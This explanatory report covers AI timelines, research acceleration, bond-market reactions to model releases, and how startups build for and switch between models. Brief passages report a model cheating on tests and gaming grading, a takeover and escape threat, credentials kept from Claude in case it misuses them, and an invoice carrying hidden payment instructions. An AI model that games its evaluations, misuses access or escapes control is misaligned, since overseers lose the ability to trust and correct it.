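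Results at lower success rates are less bleak. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. A 15-fold gap could still ruin a plan, and a company can't tell from an average whether its own work resembles the checks or the coding.

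Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is direct evidence of such gaming, but a model that games a test is still far from being able to seize control.

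Slow adoption by customers offers little protection against what Christiano fears. Labs use their strongest models internally long before customers such as insurers can buy them, and a system that escaped human control could act without any customer adopting it. His warning is therefore no reason to expect higher sales in 2028. He and Kapoor's group could agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about whether institutions will continue to determine how quickly AI takes effect.

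### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The shortest timelines depend on AI helping to build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest outside evidence that this has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these estimates a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

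This relies heavily on one report, and outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The estimate far exceeds Dario Amodei's guess in February that coding models sped up work by 15 to 20%, although models had improved a good deal by October.

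Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028. It expects overall progress to increase more slowly than the amount of code it produces and the number of experiments it runs, because research has many other bottlenecks.

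Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in AI progress in October and found no significant one, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

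Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, gave a different impression weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI helps the lab finish models sooner without making each one a bigger improvement, or if the help grew after October. But the October finding came with measurements, so a planner should give it more weight than an executive's remark until DeepMind publishes new figures.

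### Capability, reliability and revenue

Much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people putting dates on different events. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a capability will first exist, probably inside a lab. Naam's figures are about whether AI works reliably on the jobs people actually give it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan focus mostly on what happens after that, when organisations have to change before anyone earns or saves much money.

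The claims startup needs all three dates. Suppose a human reviewer takes two hours to read a file and draft a decision. On METR's tasks, the best models had an 80% horizon of more than two hours by April 2026, so the capability may already exist. But those tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas an experienced claims reviewer draws on years of knowledge of the insurer's policies and practices.

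For reliability, the startup could start from the 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's data. If that horizon doubled every 129 days, it would reach two hours around the end of 2027. That date could be too early, because Naam finds slower growth, or too late, because impossible requests may make the 12 minutes too low. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time still gets one file in five wrong, and if nobody knows which one, a reviewer has to check them all. Long procedures make this worse, because an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

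The time spent checking AI output can cancel out the savings from using it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers became the bottleneck. An insurer has little reason to pay for AI that produces more drafts if it doesn't settle more claims as a result.

Even the labs' revenue doesn't follow capability closely. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running $20 billion below earlier projections in October, after a year of large gains on tests. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, although the AI Futures Project expected growth to slow to five- to sevenfold. The two labs sell models of similar ability, so the difference must come largely from customers, prices and products.

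The startup's cash runs out in mid-2028. If its agent becomes reliable enough at the end of 2027, the startup has about six months to earn income from it. An insurer that takes nine months to approve a new supplier would pay too late.

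## Do financial markets act as if AI will transform the economy?

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so market prices also give evidence about what people expect from AI. An AI company's share price is a poor guide to its effect on the whole economy, because the price can rise when investors merely expect the company to take business from others. Economists have therefore looked at government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Around the release of new models, US bond yields have mostly moved in the opposite direction from what the simplest theory predicts, and economists disagree about why.

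### Why interest rates could reveal beliefs about AI

A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at today's price and holding it until the borrower repays. Yields fall when bond prices rise. The real yield is the return after inflation. Investors can read it from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. If enough people feel that way, lenders can charge more. Fear of extinction has the same effect, because savings are useless to people who don't live to spend them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in January 2023 and developed it that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In simplified form, the real interest rate *r* is

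*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*²

Here *ρ* is impatience, *g* is expected annual growth in consumption, *σ*² is uncertainty about that growth, and *δ* is the annual chance of either extinction or such plenty that nobody needs savings. *γ* is risk aversion, which also measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 2, another percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points, while another point of annual extinction risk raises it by one. Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution.

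Suppose investors were certain that growth would stay at 2% for five years and then jump to 10%. Average growth over the decade would be 6% instead of 2%, so the ten-year real yield would be eight points higher. If they gave the jump only an even chance, the yield would be about 3.2 points higher. The increase is less than half as large because a bond is worth more to people if growth doesn't jump and they stay poorer.

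Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in early 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

A reply on the same forum, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis), disputes that markets would correct such a mistake. It argues that an investor who bets on rising rates gets paid when money no longer matters, because everyone is either dead or rich. The sensible response is therefore to spend more now, and something like tens of millions of people would have to do so to move rates. This is a good reason not to treat low rates as proof that AI is far off. But if other investors come to expect AI, bond prices fall, and a trader who has bet on higher rates profits before AI arrives, while money is still useful.

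Real yields are no longer low. The US ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In August, Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported that real borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. Chow and colleagues would expect such a rise, but there are many other reasons for it. AI companies and governments were both selling more bonds, and Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) also lists inflation, doubts about the Federal Reserve's credibility and, above all, the growing US debt.

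Two episodes from the autumn show how hard it is to separate these causes. On October 15, the ten-year Treasury yield fell 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% despite two unexpectedly high inflation reports. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall to an AI scare. Three weeks later, a sell-off in AI shares had essentially no effect on yields. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) interprets this as a sign that government deficits, rather than the AI build-out, had been pushing yields up. Yield movements over a single day or week can't establish the cause, since other news arrives at the same time.

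### Bond yields around model releases

Averaging over many releases should cancel out much of the unrelated news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, do this with an event study, which compares asset prices around an announcement with the prices expected without it. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025, including 16 in 2025.

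Treasury yields fell around these release dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is plausible because outside testers had early access to some of the models.

Bond yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern. Their permutation test replaces the real release dates with random dates from the same calendar year, 5,000 times, and counts how often the random dates produce a change as extreme as the observed one. This assumes that labs choose release dates more or less at random within a year. Their time-shift test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for the possibility that labs react to one another's releases,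 but it needs a long stretch of later data, so it leaves out models released after July 7, 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved around the time of each one. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The table gives the probability of a change in yields at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

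| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Time shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | Permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | Time shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Metaculus date moved later | Permutation | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Metaculus date moved later | Time shift | 100% | 100% |

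The declines are therefore concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. The evidence is fairly strong over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one, which includes more unrelated news. The pattern holds if any single date is removed, including March 14, 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It loses statistical significance if certain sets of two or three dates are removed, so it depends on a small number of events.

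### What a fall in yields might mean

Andrews and Farboodi use TIPS yields for the period more than ten years ahead to work out how much beliefs would have to change. The average release lowered these yields by about 0.098 percentage points, compared with other dates. Uncertainty seems to have played little part, which leaves growth and extreme outcomes:

change in *δ* + (2 × change in *g*) = −0.098

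If the chance of an extreme outcome stayed the same, expected annual growth fell by 0.098 ÷ 2, or 0.049 points. If expected growth stayed the same, the annual chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. Any combination of the two changes with the same total would also fit.

These changes are small individually, but their total over 30 releases is hard to believe, whether lower expected growth alone or a lower chance of extreme outcomes alone explains them. In the first case, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, so an investor who expected 2% a year before ChatGPT would have expected only about 0.5% by the end of 2025. In the second, investors must have put the chance of extreme outcomes at 2.9% a year or more in 2022 and then become far less worried as AI improved.

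The extreme-outcome explanation also fails a more direct test. Ordinary Treasuries and TIPS would both be worthless after such an outcome, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same percentage. But long-dated Treasuries outperformed TIPS, which suggests that investors also lowered their expectations of inflation.

The paper's conclusion has changed along with its sample. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), appeared in July. That September, Andrews and Farboodi reported on releases from 2023 and 2024 only and interpreted the lower yields as a sign of lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No". The 2026 version adds the Metaculus split and concludes that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.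 It does not settle whether they expect more growth or less, because several other explanations are consistent with falling yields.

AI's effect on interest rates may depend partly on who holds bonds. Caleb Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models an economy in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain this mechanism by saying that AI moves wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more even as the economy booms. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), used a different model and found that expectations of AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. The direction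 of the effect evidently depends heavily on the model.

Saving by the wealthy could also lower bond yields without anyone expecting to become poorer. Rich households save a larger share of what they gain, so if AI mostly enriches them, as the economist Ricardo Caballero proposes, some of their extra savings would go into safe bonds.

Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes government debt safer because faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully accounted for it, lower yields by about 70 basis points. Around the 17 releases in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days. If yields respond to growth forecasts as Lustig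 and his coauthors estimate, investors needed to raise those forecasts by only about 0.013 points per release to produce that fall. The estimate is rough, and the article elsewhere gives 101 basis points instead of 70 for the same scenario, but under this interpretation the fall in yields reflects good news about growth.

Andrews and Farboodi could partly test only this one of the three explanations, and the results don't favour it. If investors had come to see the US government as a safer borrower, the cost of insurance against its default should have dropped, but it barely moved over most of the period around releases.

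None of the three explanations easily explains why yields didn't rise when the Metaculus date moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the releases around which the date moved later weren't really bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

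### Open models and share prices

That study's sample leaves out most open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) compared 24 releases of closed models with 23 releases of open-weight models from developers such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Thirty-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower 15 trading days after a closed release, but 11 to 15 basis points higher after an open-weight one. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero.

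Yields fell after releases of closed AI models but rose after releases of open ones, which weakens any claim that AI progress in general lowers yields. Open models may raise yields because they let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies borrow to do it. The rise is less certain than the fall, because in some tests Björkegren couldn't distinguish the rise from the general trend.

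Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Andrews and Farboodi still found the difference after adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, but with less statistical significance. The two studies cover mostly the same events but disagree about which feature of a release matters, and there are too few releases to decide between them.

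Share prices show more clearly that investors care about new models. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models. They estimated how closely each US company's share price had followed that growth over 13 weeks and sorted the companies into five groups by this exposure. In the five trading days after 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the most exposed group outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only marginally significant. The gap was smaller after 36 releases by other developers.

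The most exposed group also beat the least exposed by 0.6% in an average week, and by 0.34% in weeks without a major release. A 0.6% weekly advantage compounds to about 37% a year before trading costs, which is far too large to last. It probably reflects a run of good news about AI between March 2024 and March 2026 rather than a permanent reward for owning these shares.

It is also unclear what the exposure measure captures. Technology companies' average exposure was close to zero, and AMD, which sells AI chips, had one of the most negative scores among large companies. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use, and developers make up an unusually large share of its customers.

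Even if these results are correct, they show only which companies gain relative to others. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index of large US companies moved little around releases. Investors may therefore expect AI to shift profits between companies, but not yet expect it to make companies as a whole much more profitable.

### Why prices don't give a date for AGI

Bond yields depend on consumption, and AGI could exist for years before it changes consumption much. If Sam Altman is right that businesses will adapt slowly, an investor could expect AGI in 2028 and still see no reason to demand a higher yield on a five-year bond.

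Even if real yields depended only on AI, the same yield could reflect different beliefs about when growth will jump. In the earlier example, an even chance that growth jumps to 10% in five years raised the ten-year real yield by about 3.2 points. Certainty that the same jump will come in eight years has the same effect. In theory, seven-year bond yields would differ between the two cases, but deficits, inflation and central banks move those yields too.

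Event studies measure only how prices change around a release, so they can't recover what investors believed beforehand. The AGI dates in Andrews and Farboodi's paper come from Metaculus volunteers, and bond yields don't provide such dates. As long as a fall in yields can mean either faster or slower growth, yields also can't show whether investors now expect AGI earlier or later than before.

The claims startup can't tell from bond prices whether AGI will arrive before its cash runs out in mid-2028, but high yields affect its next funding round whatever their cause. At a real yield of 2.91%, a safe dollar due in ten years is worth 75 cents today, compared with 91 cents at 1%. Investors who can earn 2.91% without risk will pay less for a startup whose profits are a decade away.

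## How do product teams build for models that have not been released?

Labs often release a new model before a product team can finish building a feature, so a feature designed around today's model may reach customers when the latest model has different weaknesses. Some teams therefore design for the model they expect to have at launch. They use a fixed set of tests to check whether a new model can do what they designed for, and they delete software that new models make unnecessary.

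### Altman's two strategies

In April 2024, Sam Altman told the podcast 20VC that startups building on AI could either assume that models would not improve and design products around the current versions, or assume that OpenAI would keep improving its models at the same pace. Altman thought 95% of startups should choose the second strategy, but many had chosen the first, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*. He warned that OpenAI would "steamroll" companies built solely on GPT-4 if GPT-5 was as big a leap as GPT-4 had been.

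Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer at the time, suggested judging a startup by how it reacts to the idea of models getting 100 times better. Founders who keep asking to try the newest model first are probably on the right track.

*What do startups get wrong about ai?* also quotes, and then criticises, Altman's example of an AI tutor. In the example, one company builds a tutor that works for sixth-graders today and will work for older students as models improve. Another company puts all its effort into getting a tutor to just barely work for eighth-grade history, with people correcting its factual errors. The next model improves the first company's product and makes much of the second company's work pointless.

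The same article objects that labs have limited resources and concentrate on a few large markets, especially those where answers are easy to check, such as coding, and that they will ignore many smaller uses for years. Eric Olson, who runs the scientific search engine Consensus, made a similar argument in the Fortune article *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will ‘steamroll’ AI startups. I run one* (2024). He wrote that niche problems rarely hold a large company's attention long enough for it to solve them fully, and gave Google's neglect of Google Scholar as an example.

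A small market protects a startup from competing products sold by AI labs, but improvements in the labs' models can still make the startup's work less valuable. For example, OpenAI may never sell software for reviewing insurance claims. But if its next general model reads long files reliably, a claims startup's error checks will lose most of their value, and every competitor can rent the same model. Olson partly agrees, pointing out that startups building on OpenAI's models also gain any new capability.

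By 2026 Altman was more encouraging to founders and expected even faster progress. At Startup School, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator, he said companies founded now would be more valuable than those of the past. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman* also quotes him as saying the next six months would feel "maybe equivalent to the last two years of model progress".

That would be a fourfold acceleration. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, time horizons grow about 50-fold in two years but less than threefold in six months. A founder who planned on a 50-fold gain and got less than threefold would have a product that didn't work. The newsletter's advice to stop designing features around current limits is therefore risky for a company that needs revenue from the current model.

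### From a task that nearly works to a feature

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in a Y Combinator interview excerpted by Versolexis, "We build for the model six months from now." He tells founders to look for work the model does badly today, because the model will get good at it.

The most useful tasks are those the model sometimes completes. If it always fails, the team has little idea how many releases it will have to wait, while competitors can already offer any feature the model always handles. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the company-card and expense-software firm Ramp, looks for such tasks by giving new models hard problems from Ramp's own code, and he wants his staff to retry the failures on the next release. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, he says Ramp builds for three to six months ahead, which is one or two new models if a lab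 improves its best one about every 12 weeks.

A slow planning process can use up that whole period. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that product managers two years earlier typically spent six months agreeing on requirements with other teams before anyone wrote code.

Once a team has chosen a task, it needs tests that show when a model can do it. Cherny gives every new model the same set, and Claude Fable was the first to pass them all. He now needs harder tests, since those a current model already passes can't show whether the next one is better. Ramp's engineers also read traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. For each failure, they work out what the agent should have done and whether it lacked information or a tool. A better model won't fix a failure caused by a lack of database access.

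The feature also has to be useful before the better model comes out. Sengottuvelu says Ramp must make its product work today "because otherwise we won't have a business". One way is to have people finish the work. When something breaks at Ramp, an agent investigates and posts a likely cause, and engineers take over. Sengottuvelu also had Fable write a large piece of code for Ramp's testing system, then ran it alongside the existing code for a few weeks without replacing it.

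With each release, the team reruns its tests and looks for parts of the harness it can delete. Ramp has repeatedly removed such parts because newer models made them unnecessary. Cherny says no part of Claude Code is more than six months old. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on getting Claude to build complete applications without human help. According to Zapvol's *Agent = Model + Harness*, Anthropic's harness had divided this work into short stages, but Claude Opus 4.6 planned well enough that they were no longer needed.

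Better models can also justify adding to a harness. Opus 4.6 was better at deciding when to hand part of a job to a second copy of itself, and letting it do so improved its results on a web-research test by 2.8%, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*.

Security controls need different treatment. Anthropic's engineers had a system in which code written by Claude ran in the same place as login credentials. They moved the credentials out of Claude's reach rather than limit what each one allowed, because limits would have relied on Claude not finding a way to misuse the credentials, an assumption that becomes less safe as Claude improves.

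These accounts come mostly from software engineering, where a computer can run thousands of tests overnight. Ramp's examples are internal tools, whose users are more forgiving than paying customers. Anthropic published the interview to promote its own product. The method should still work for insurance claims, but the tests will cost more because experienced reviewers have to agree on the right answers.

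### A document-review product that passes 60% of its tests

Suppose the claims startup is building a product that reviews the documents in a claim file. Its engineers write 200 tests based on closed claims. Today's model passes 120, or 60%, but it is much better at some jobs than others.

To decide what to launch, the startup needs to know when an imperfect answer still saves time. Suppose each job takes a person 30 minutes by hand, checking the AI's answer takes 10 minutes, and a wrong answer means starting again. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the average time is

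10 + 30 × (1 − *p*) minutes

The AI saves time only if *p* is above one-third, which is the checking time divided by the time it takes to do the task by hand. The table applies this threshold to today's model and to an imagined next one.

| Job | Tests passed today | Minutes per job today | Tests passed by next model | Minutes per job with next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find dates, amounts and policy numbers | 58 of 60 | 11.0 | 59 of 60 | 10.5 |
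| Summarise medical reports | 38 of 50 | 17.2 | 47 of 50 | 11.8 |
| Find contradictions between documents | 19 of 50 | 28.6 | 36 of 50 | 18.4 |
| Recommend whether to pay | 5 of 40 | 36.3 | 14 of 40 | 29.5 |
| All jobs | 120 of 200 | | 156 of 200 | |

The startup launches the first two jobs now and has a reviewer check every result. Even dates and amounts need review, because two failures in 60 tests are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 11%.

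The company withholds the search for contradictions, which would save less than 90 seconds per file. With the insurers' permission, it can run the search on new claims without showing reviewers the results, then compare those results with what the reviewers find. It also withholds payment recommendations, which take longer to check and correct than to make by hand.

Today's model loses track of long files, so the engineers wrote a splitter that cuts each file into 20-page pieces and combines the answers. When the next model comes out, they run all 200 tests with and without the splitter.

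| Model | Passed with splitter | Passed without splitter |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 120 | 96 |
| Next model | 141 | 156 |

The splitter raises the old model's passes by 24 but lowers the new model's by 15, because it separates documents that contradict each other. A team that switched models but kept the splitter would see 141 passes and underestimate the improvement. The startup deletes the splitter and launches the search for contradictions, again with a reviewer checking the results. It still withholds payment recommendations, since saving half a minute isn't worth the risk of a wrong payment.

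Another part of the harness checks that every amount the model quotes appears in the file. The engineers can test the product without this check and delete it if accuracy doesn't fall. They should keep the control that stops the software from issuing payments regardless of the test results, because old claims are unlikely to include an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a fraudster.

The new model may also make new mistakes despite the rise from 120 to 156. If it passes 40 tests that the old one failed but fails four that the old one passed, the net gain is still 36. Those four failures could be in features that customers already use, so the engineers need to examine them before switching.

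### If the better model comes late or early

If the next model is late, the claims startup is left with a weak product. Claude Code fitted its market poorly in its first months because the model wasn't good enough yet, according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*. Anthropic could afford to wait, and it trained the model that Cherny was waiting for. The startup has 18 months of cash and can't see the lab's schedule, but it can limit the damage by including in its contracts only the two jobs that already work.

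If the next model arrives early, the startup wastes work on the splitter. A month spent building it may still be worthwhile if it wins the first customers, but not if the new model comes out a week after launch.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own examples, is a more expensive version of this problem. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that PayPal fine-tuned a small model for an agent that helps people shop, which improved accuracy, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because the work requires specialists who have to repeat it for every new model. The claims startup's 200 tests, by contrast, will be useful with any model, which is a good reason to write them before the splitter.

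### How often companies change models

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to many AI models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Taken literally, that half-life means a model loses half its use in six weeks and seven-eighths in 18 weeks.

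Companies can shift traffic to new models without replacing the model in every product every six weeks. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* found in May that its high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average, so a team can give some work to a new model and leave the rest where it is. The July edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that token volume rose 29% in June. Two months at that rate would raise traffic by 66%. If new models handled all the added traffic, they would carry 40% of the total without anyone changing an existing product. Vercel's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch models more than most companies.

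People often use models that are far from the best available. In August, the investor Tunguz found that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models that were not state of the art. The six models that handled most of those tokens performed about 77% as well as the best models and cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5.

Replacing the model in a working product is slower than Vercel's figures suggest. Marshall reports an October VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a live system while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% that needed more than a month. Only 13% found the change almost effortless, while 45% either had to rework the application after performance fell or went back to the old model.

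Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to one model and then find that a new one behaves differently. Box now tests models and harnesses in combination, as the claims startup did with its splitter. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* notes that a new model or prompt can change a product's speed, cost and failure rate without any obvious change to the code, so ordinary code review won't catch these problems.

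A planned model upgrade can take longer than an emergency replacement. Justin Bartak's small company, Orbyt Labs, sells software for job seekers. In *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change*, Bartak (2026) reports that he lost one day when a government ban suddenly took away the model he was using, but spent a month on a version upgrade he chose to make. For a full quarter, each forced decision about models came less than three weeks after the last one. This is only one company's experience, but the month-long upgrade fits VentureBeat's results.

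### Where the 58% figure comes from

In September, AI Founders' *Four Labs Shipped New Models in One Week. Switching Still Isn't Safe* (2026) reported the widely repeated statistic that 58% of companies that had tried to switch their main AI vendor said the move failed or took far more effort than expected.

Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications and AI models, surveyed 542 American executives and other decision-makers between January 30 and February 6, 2026, all at organisations that paid for AI. Flanigan (2026) reports in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* that 66% had tried to migrate between AI platforms. Of those, 58% said the migration failed or took significantly more effort than expected, which is about 38% of everyone surveyed.

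Zapier doesn't report how many of the 58% failed outright, so the figure isn't a failure rate. The article also refers to moves between AI platforms in general, not only changes of a company's main vendor. Changing a whole platform can mean moving data and retraining staff, which is more work than changing the model inside one product. And Zapier has a commercial reason to emphasise the difficulty of switching, because it advertises its own software as the solution.

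Both articles contrast the 58% with the 89% of respondents who thought they could switch vendors within a month. The two figures are compatible, because a company that expected a move to take three days but needed three weeks would have found it much harder than expected and still finished within a month.

Testing a new model costs the claims startup much less than adopting it. At $2 a run, all 200 tests cost $400, or $2,400 if the engineers run each one six times, as METR does. If fully switching models takes an engineer a month, adopting all six improved models that one lab might release in 18 months would take a third of that engineer's time. The startup can test all six and switch only when a model makes a new feature possible or cuts costs substantially. If two or three models meet that standard, the engineer spends two or three months switching instead of six.

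## How quickly can a new model make a startup's product obsolete?

In the best-known cases, a company was visibly in trouble five to ten months after a rival AI capability appeared. Other companies facing the same threat have kept growing for years.

A product can become obsolete in four ways. A model may gain the product's main feature, so people no longer need to buy the product separately. A lab may launch a competing product. Customers may use AI to build their own version. Or AI may make software so cheap to develop that many new companies enter the market. These often overlap, but each affects a different business metric first, and revenue is usually one of the last to change.

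Suppose the claims startup has 24 insurers on one-year contracts, two of which come up for renewal each month. Then a new general model reviews claims so well that no new insurers sign up and half of the existing ones leave at renewal. The startup loses one customer a month, so it still has 21 after three months and 12 after a year. Revenue is down only 12.5% after the first quarter, even though new sales stopped on the first day. The contracts give the startup time to respond, but a founder who watches only revenue will lose much of that time by noticing the problem late.

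### When the model gains the feature

When a general chatbot can replace a startup's product, new sign-ups usually fall first, because people who have never paid for the product can easily try the chatbot instead. Existing customers tend to leave later because they have already set up their work around the product. Jeff Tang, who ran the software startup Athens Research, voiced the fear that "every time a new GPT gets released, a bunch of startups just die" in an interview quoted in Sacra's *New GPT releases kill startups*.

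OpenAI's first developer day, on November 6, 2023, did much to spread that idea, five months before Sam Altman's "steamroll" warning. The company announced a version of GPT-4 that could take in about 300 pages at once, built-in document search for developers, and a way for anyone to make a custom chatbot. Startups were already selling all of these in some form. The Information, a technology news site, called the day an "extinction event" for other AI startups and expected it to hurt several prominent ones.

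The announcements threatened particular features, however, and a startup can keep its customers after one of its features becomes obsolete. OpenAI also cut its prices that day, which helped every application company that paid to use its models. A startup that charged people to ask questions about a PDF had a serious problem, but one that used document search as part of a larger product could now delete some code and pay less.

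Jasper, which sells AI writing software to marketers, launched in early 2021 on top of OpenAI's GPT-3. In October 2022 it raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. ChatGPT came out six weeks later and could write a product description or a blog post for free. Jasper laid off staff in July 2023, a little over seven months after ChatGPT's release, and that September it reportedly cut the internal value of its shares by 20% and replaced its chief executive. Jasper responded by focusing on large companies' marketing departments, which want text that follows their brand rules and passes through their approval process.

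GPT-3 could already write passable advertising copy before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's better writing was only part of Jasper's problem. Many of Jasper's customers had been paying for a convenient way to use a model, which OpenAI then offered for free. Jasper's original feature lost much of its value, but the company stayed in business.

Chegg, which has sold homework help to students by subscription since around 2010, lost far more. On May 1, 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, chief executive Dan Rosensweig told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and was slowing growth in new customers. The shares lost almost half their value the next day. Chegg's revenue had already been shrinking slightly before ChatGPT came out, and AI made the decline much worse.

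The full damage took years to appear. Chegg's revenue was $77.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to AP's *Chegg* (2025), and $46.5 million a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Revenue from academic services, which include homework help, fell by half, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million. The company blamed wider use of free and paid AI services, which compete with it for subscribers, and weaker traffic to its site, which means fewer people discover it. It had sued Google in February 2025, arguing that AI summaries in search results kept students from reaching its pages.

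Chegg has tried to replace the lost business with training in job skills. Chegg (2025) expected this division to bring in about $70 million in 2025. Over the next year, the division's quarterly revenue fell from $17.6 million to $16.4 million, and its share of Chegg's revenue rose from 23% to 35% only because homework help shrank much faster. In September 2026 Chegg added a platform to help students find work, which attracted more than 100,000 visitors by early November.

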